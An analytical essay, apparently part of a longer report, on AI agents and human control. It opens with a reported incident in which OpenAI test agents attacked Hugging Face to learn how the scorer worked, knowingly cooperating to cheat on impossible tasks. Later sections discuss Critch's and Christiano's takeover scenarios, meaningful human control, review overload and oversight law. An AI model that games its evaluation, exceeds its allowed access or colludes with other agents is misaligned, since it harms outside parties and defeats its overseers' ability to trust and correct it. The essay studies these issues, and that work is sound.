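Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the other agents cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part, most of them soon after they arrived. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused.

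OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models acted against the goals of their tasks while "operating under reduced safeguards". These are separate failures, which the replacement test helps to distinguish. If another company had run the same models with working isolation, the agents might still have tried to cheat, but Hugging Face would probably have been unharmed. Better-behaved models under OpenAI's weak isolation could have reached the outside world, but would not have been inclined to attack anyone. OpenAI was responsible for the tasks, the reduced safeguards and the isolation. It had also trained the models, so the agents' conduct was partly its doing.

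No one has tested other companies' models on the same tasks under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much the choice of model mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both from OpenAI, took part in the incident, and OpenAI says the unreleased model primarily drove it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which would apply the replacement test to the causes of the agents' behaviour.

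The incident also shows how much a group of agents can do without any of them learning in the usual sense. These were tests, so the models' weights presumably stayed fixed. The agents stored their findings on the shared board and assigned each other work. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the same milestones, even if it ran for a very long time. The board served as an organizational learning loop with no people in it, and the process took days. Fixed weights gave little protection here, but the models already knew the field well.

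The agents gained unauthorized access, but they did so to get a passing score rather than to take power. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". The inquiry left out earlier incidents during training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

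### Whether firms run by aligned AI would serve their owners

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something OpenAI did not want, whereas Critch's Production Web is supposed to end badly even if each company's AI does roughly what its owners ask. Readers of Critch's post doubted that this was possible, including Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a similar disaster. He asked why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. He argued that a company run by aligned AI would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and grow quickly, and could spend the proceeds as its owners wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI chief executive would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. Christiano concluded that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that the AI systems are misaligned.

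Christiano also thinks that looking after people costs too little to decide the competition. He supposed that most of the economy saves and reinvests 99% of its income while one owner saves only 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, because the share is multiplied by

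10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

which is a fall of 31%.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Each board wants the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch compared 1 with 0.9999, each multiplied by itself a million times: the first is still 1, while the second is practically zero. The comparison is persuasive only if small departures from the owners' wishes compound. If each decision wasted 0.01% of its own value and had no effect on the next, the owners would hardly notice.

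Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. So they were partly disagreeing about what "misalignment" means. Another reader proposed the better question of how much work it takes to keep the AI doing what the board really wants. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a board that skips the work is giving in to competition, as Critch says. If it takes a large fraction of the effort of training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned to begin with.

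Another commenter argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the great powers that they too would die, and that there are few enough of these governments to strike a deal. Critch was less confident, and in 2021 he put the chance that competing cultures would race each other into human extinction this century at 10% or more. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3%.

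Christiano's objection is strong against the claim that such companies would kill their own shareholders. It is much less reassuring for a refund clerk who owns no shares, because an AI that faithfully serves the retailer's owners may have no reason to serve her. She would depend on taxes, which Christiano points out already move a great deal of wealth from people who save a lot to people who save little. But the state distributing that money would be the kind Kulveit and colleagues warn about, which no longer needs its citizens. Good alignment could therefore prevent extinction and still leave most people without influence.

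### Whether a firm can be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can be an agent in its own right. On their account, a group qualifies if it forms something like beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. They pay particular attention to cases where a group's conclusions differ from its members'.

Suppose three managers must decide whether to stop human review of refunds. They agree to stop it only if the agent is accurate enough and the saving is worthwhile.

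| | Accurate enough? | Worthwhile saving? | Stop the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three managers vote on each condition separately and the firm draws its conclusion from the results, it will stop the review, even though two of the three think it should not. Giving each manager a perfectly obedient AI adviser would not change this, because the result comes from the firm's procedure for combining their views. Aligning every AI system with the person it works for therefore does not determine what the organization will do.

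Treating a whole market as an agent goes a step further. Critch informally defines an agent in a way that could include a process running across several agents, provided the process tends to continue when somebody interferes with one of them. He advises against applying this definition to the Production Web because he thinks it would confuse more than it would help. A market has nobody to hold responsible, unlike a firm, which has a board that can answer questions, sign contracts and pay damages.

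### What each diagnosis recommends

If the danger lies in the agent, the natural remedy is to make models that would not do harm even when they could. Such models would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But models that obey their developer offer no protection if the developer's leaders are the threat. Nielsen argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

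Limits on access are useful whether the danger lies in the firm or in the AI agent. The retailer's £100 cap on refunds limits the damage from a badly behaved agent and from a badly chosen measure equally well. The difficulty is deciding who sets the limit. A rule that only vetted organizations may use the most capable models would keep those models from most of those who would use them to seize power, but not from the company that built them.

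Liability makes a firm pay for the harm its agents do. El and Zou observe that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, and that the organizations responsible may answer for it only if a court finds them liable. Liability works best when someone can trace an injury to a particular firm, as Hugging Face could. It can do little about gradual displacement, because a shop that replaces its clerks with cheaper software has usually broken no law, and its customers are better off.

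Competition policy can reduce one danger while increasing another. Critch wants to ease competitive pressure, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable. If all the kitchenware retailers agreed to keep a person checking large refunds, a regulator might treat the agreement as collusion. Breaking up a dominant AI company would make it harder for one small group to seize control, but adding competitors would increase the pressure to drop slow human checks. Part of that pressure comes from unequal rules. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies employing people must comply with minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, while using AI systems carries few equivalent costs. A government could narrow that gap without deciding whether firms or agents are to blame.

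Compulsory investigation of serious incidents would also help both those who see the danger in the firm and those who see it in the AI agent. A reader of the post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wants lawmakers to consider giving outside investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Without such access, the public has to rely on what a company chooses to release to judge whether its models or its precautions failed.

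Both diagnoses can be true of the same disaster. Critch compares them to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. In the comments, he agreed with a reader who said that the Production Web would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either alignment or coordination. If the disaster requires both to fail, its probability depends on whether one failure makes the other more likely. Suppose coordination has a 40% chance of failing and alignment a 30% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 12%. But companies racing each other may cut short the testing of their models. If alignment fails in 60% of the cases where coordination does, the chance of both doubles to 24%.

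## Whether engineers who configure the system keep control of it

The retailer's staff choose the refund agent's model, its limits, the tests a new version must pass and the measure of success. They can still lose control of the agent if they have far more changes to approve than they can read, or if they are all working towards a target that nobody has thought about for a year.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

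The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control but had no detailed account of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions. The conditions are meant to exclude cases where someone is only nominally "in the loop", such as an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

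One condition, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons for acting and the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A refund agent would have the same fault if it rejected badly spelled claims because the fraudsters in its old cases happened to spell badly.

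The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such a gap as a situation where no moral agent is responsible. The retailer would have one if its engineers knew that the agent judged photographs poorly, while the head of customer service answered for refunds but assumed that the agent examined photographs as a clerk would.

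On this account, people can exercise control long before the event. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, and an engineer who sets a refund limit in March can control a payment in June. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, and a retailer that deliberately uses a refund agent to wear customers down is in control of the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, so two people could agree on every fact about a refund agent and still disagree about whether it is under control.

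### Control over actions, configuration and goals

People can control the refund agent by approving individual refunds, changing its configuration, or choosing its goals. They can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another.

| Level | What people decide | How control can fail even though people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | Whether to pay this refund | They approve cases faster than they can read them |
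| Configuration | Which prompts, documents, tools, limits and tests to use | They accept changes they don't understand |
| Goals | What counts as success, and what the agent must never do to achieve it | They keep working to a target that no longer reflects what they want |

Suppose that after Christmas the agent sends the supervisor 200 large refunds a day and she has half an hour to review them. With nine seconds for each, she approves nearly all of them without opening the photograph. She no longer has real control over individual refunds, even though she presses the button every time. The engineers may still control the configuration, because they read every change to it and the harness never refunds more than the customer spent.

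Another shop has the opposite problem. A clerk there examines each proposed refund carefully, but software rewrites the agent's prompts every night and nobody reads the new ones. If a new prompt leads the agent to discourage customers from requesting refunds, their cases never reach the clerk, so she can't catch the problem however careful she is.

In a third shop, the clerk reads every case and the engineers understand every line of the configuration, but the managers' metric counts a customer who gives up as a success. A director could correct the metric without reading a prompt. But she would need the engineers to turn her new definition of success into tests and rules, so her control over the goals depends on someone controlling the configuration.

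### Why checking single actions gets more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argued in 2025 that approving an agent's individual actions can become harder as the agent makes fewer mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that people who review output that is almost always right have little reason to stay alert, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

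A simplified calculation shows how it works. Suppose the retailer can't see whether the supervisor really examined a case, so it pays her a bonus b for each case in which no mistake later comes to light. Examining a case takes effort worth c to her and reveals any mistake. The agent is wrong with probability q. If she examines the case, she gains b − c. If she approves it unread, she gains (1 − q)b on average. She has a financial reason to examine it only if

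b − c ≥ (1 − q)b, and therefore b ≥ c/q.

If c is 20p and the agent is wrong in 5% of cases, the bonus must be at least £4 per case. If the agent improves and is wrong in only 0.5%, the bonus must be at least £40 for the same 20p of effort. Reviewing a case also prevents less harm on average. If a mistake costs the retailer L, the review is worth qL per case, so it pays for itself only if L is at least c/q². That threshold rises from £80 with the weaker agent to £8,000 with the better one, so a bank might still pay for the review but a kettle retailer would not.

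This argument about incentives is theoretical and leaves out pride in one's work. The retailer could also change the incentive by planting known mistakes. If it plants them in 5% of cases, a supervisor who approves everything will be wrong in at least 5% of cases, however good the agent is, and the necessary bonus falls from £40 to about £3.60. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* likewise advises firms to consider how they design incentives as well as how good their tools are. A firm that doesn't want to pay for either remedy has a strong reason to stop reviewing individual actions and rely on the configuration.

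### The case for control through the configuration

An engineer who changes the configuration makes one decision that applies to thousands of refunds, so she can justify spending a day on it. She can see what she is changing, and a manager can read and dispute an instruction such as "Ask for no photograph with this supplier's kettles". She can test the change on stored cases before it affects any customer. The log records who made the change and why, so the retailer knows whom to ask if it causes harm. She can delete the line when the supplier improves its lids.

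Weight updates are much harder to inspect. Training on a day's refunds may slightly change billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones contain the lesson about kettles. Cursor had to monitor its coding model's behaviour to discover that the model had learned to put off risky edits. Firms still have some control, because they can test new weights and restore old ones. But restoring old weights also discards every good lesson learned since, whereas an engineer can remove one bad rule and keep the rest.

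Frozen weights also give people time to understand a model, because the faults an engineer finds in May will still be there in July unless the vendor has replaced the model. Some limits don't depend on the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't safely deal with cyclists might remain under control if it has a separate lane. The £100 refund cap similarly keeps the agent away from decisions it may handle badly.

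The case that engineers keep control is strong for limits written in code and weaker for prompts. Anyone can read a prompt, but its effect depends on weights that nobody can read. In Malenfant's experiment, an optimized prompt almost stopped the agents from checking for each other, and the success rate did not reflect the change. Control through prompts therefore depends at least as much on measuring the right behaviour as on reading the text.

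### More changes than people can read

Reading every change is practical only while changes are few. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the target of doubling their output within twelve months with the help of AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted, usually after a colleague's review.

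The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, they compared each developer's output before and after that person began using it. They allowed for other causes by using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months as a comparison group. Output per active developer doubled in the tenth month after the announcement, but review did not keep up with the increase.

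| Measure | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were doing more reviewing, although these shares make it look like less. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

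He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. However, they warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also had no second company for comparison, so their figures on review don't prove that AI caused all of the changes they describe. The study covers code of every kind, so it doesn't show what happened to prompts and harness code specifically. A firm that keeps these in the same system as its other code would send them to the same overworked reviewers.

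Open-source AI projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how people treat AI's work. Among "fleet operators", roughly the people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

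AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Human review has also become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

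### Changes that look harmless one at a time

Even a team that read every change could miss what several changes do together. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that buyers of one supplier's kettles need not send a photograph with a claim. A month later, a colleague lets the agent pay immediately whenever it has all the evidence the rules require. Each change is sensible and passes its tests, but together they make the agent pay anyone who owns one of these kettles and says the lid is cracked. The stored test cases came from honest customers, so the loss appears only once dishonest customers learn that they don't need a photograph. A file with 40 rules contains 780 pairs of rules, and a file with 80 contains 3,160, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the pairs a careful reviewer would have to consider.

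Engineers whose bonuses depend on the agent's success rate may also have a reason not to look behind it, since they gain nothing by discovering that some of the successes are customers who gave up. Both the engineer and the agent then respond to the success rate rather than to the reason the retailer cared about it. This can happen without anyone cheating. In one case, developers had a target for merged pull requests. Researchers checked whether they had met it by splitting work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The developers seem to have done real work, but management could not tell from the number of merged pull requests how much less of that work people were examining.

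Competition adds to the pressure to skip review, more for some firms than others. If careful review adds three days to each of the retailer's 17-day A/B tests, the retailer can run 18 tests a year instead of 21, a small disadvantage against a rival that skips review. But if a firm tests changes on stored cases in an hour, the three days of review account for nearly all of its delay. Firms with the fastest automated tests therefore have the most incentive to drop human review, and they also make the most changes.

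### Whether people still write better instructions

A firm short of reviewers could let models write more of the configuration. How much it would lose depends on what people contribute. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured that contribution for skills, which it defines as folders of instructions that may also include scripts and reference material. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work, and automatic tests judge the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills supplied by human contributors raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

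With three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills in one session and then attempt the task in another.

| Agent | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models performed worse when given skills they had written themselves, but only partly because the skills were badly written. In 10 of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill. When an agent did rely on one, it could repeat a mistake that the skill stated as fact. For a task about a scanned object, the model wrote a skill stating that the measurements were in millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about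 a thousand. The skill that people had supplied warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this example is less clear than it seems.

The comparison probably exaggerates the human advantage. The models had to write instructions before attempting the task, whereas the contributors drew on earlier experience or on skills others had published. Li and colleagues also rejected candidate tasks in which skills made no measurable difference. A model that can study the records of its failures does much better, as the searches for new harness code have shown.

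*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that self-written skills lowered success by less in an earlier version of the benchmark, an average of 1.3 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the tasks changed between versions, so the scores are not directly comparable. The larger drop in the later version therefore doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing skills.

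People may be as useful for choosing skills as for writing them. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents received the human-supplied skills mixed with distracting ones from a collection of 34,000. They performed substantially worse than when they had to load the right skills and saw no others. If the retailer lets its agent add a skill after every unusual case, somebody will have to keep the collection small.

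In programming, human authors seem to add much less. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with the shared instruction files that many software projects now keep. Developer-written files raised success slightly and model-written files lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both kinds of file made the work longer and more expensive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on real software changes and also found no benefit. The agents failed because they carried out the work badly, not because they lacked information about the project.

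These results are compatible if human instructions help mainly when they contain something the model can't find for itself. A coding agent can read the project's code, which already contains most of what an instruction file would tell it. That would explain why human-supplied skills in *SkillsBench* added 11.6 points in software engineering and 28.8 in natural science. A person still has to supply facts like the supervisor's observation about kettle lids, unless the agent has access to the supplier's records and a reason to look at them.

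### When AI agents write the configuration

AI systems are nevertheless taking over work of this kind. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also covers work such as training new models, so it does not measure how often AI writes a firm's configuration. But if the estimate is roughly right, Claude went from doing research tasks to leading them within months in a sizable part of the company's work.

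An engineer who writes a change herself has to think about why it should work. When an agent writes it, she can approve it without doing so, and the explanation she reads may come from the same agent. The log still has her name beside the change, but her name is no longer evidence that she understood it, as tracing requires. She is in much the same position as the supervisor with 200 refunds to approve, and Bastani and Cachon's argument applies to her too, because she gains less from reading the agent's changes as they get better.

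Automated reviewers can help, provided they don't miss the same faults as whoever wrote the change. If an engineer and an automated reviewer each miss one faulty change in five, only one in 25 gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in five does when they miss the same ones. A firm that uses one model both to write and to review its changes should therefore expect less protection than the review coverage suggests.

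People could keep control by writing the conditions that a change must meet instead of reading each change, as Kang and colleagues did for new harnesses. An engineer who can't read 5,000 changes a year may be able to learn 200 test cases thoroughly. This can satisfy the tracking condition if the tests represent what people care about, and the tracing condition if somebody understands what a passing version might still do wrong. It fails if the agent can also rewrite the tests. The retailer could let an agent edit prompts and documents freely, but require a person to approve any change to the tests, the permissions or the definition of success. This is similar to the advice from He and colleagues to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer examine.

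Anthropic has described a future in which AI's efficiency gains continue while people keep control of the direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in this scenario a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now. They could choose the company's goals, but they would have to rely on tests, samples and other AI systems to check whether it was pursuing them.

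### What the law requires

Many laws and policies respond to such worries by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the computer, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they can't. He says that requiring oversight may therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the vendor and the agency avoid blame. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review.

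Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much;
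- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The retailer's refund agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, but an agent that interviews job applicants, like micro1's Zara, probably would if employers used it in the EU.

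Article 14 deals mostly with the person who watches the system at work. It sets no minimum time per case and has no rule about who chooses the system's goals, though other parts of the Act cover risk management and record-keeping. A supervisor could have a stop button, the authority to overrule the agent and a certificate for training on automation bias, and still have only nine seconds per case. A regulator might well find her oversight ineffective, but would need evidence of how she performed. Green wrote about the 2021 draft of the Act, but his demand for such evidence applies equally to the final text.

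Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also argue that AI agents need more than a human in the loop, and treat auditing past work, monitoring it live and steering it as separate practices. A firm can test any of these by planting mistakes. The retailer could slip twenty wrong refunds into the supervisor's queue and twenty faulty rules into the engineers' list of changes, each with a safeguard that stops it from taking effect. If the supervisor catches four and the engineers catch seventeen, the retailer has more control through its engineers than through its supervisor.
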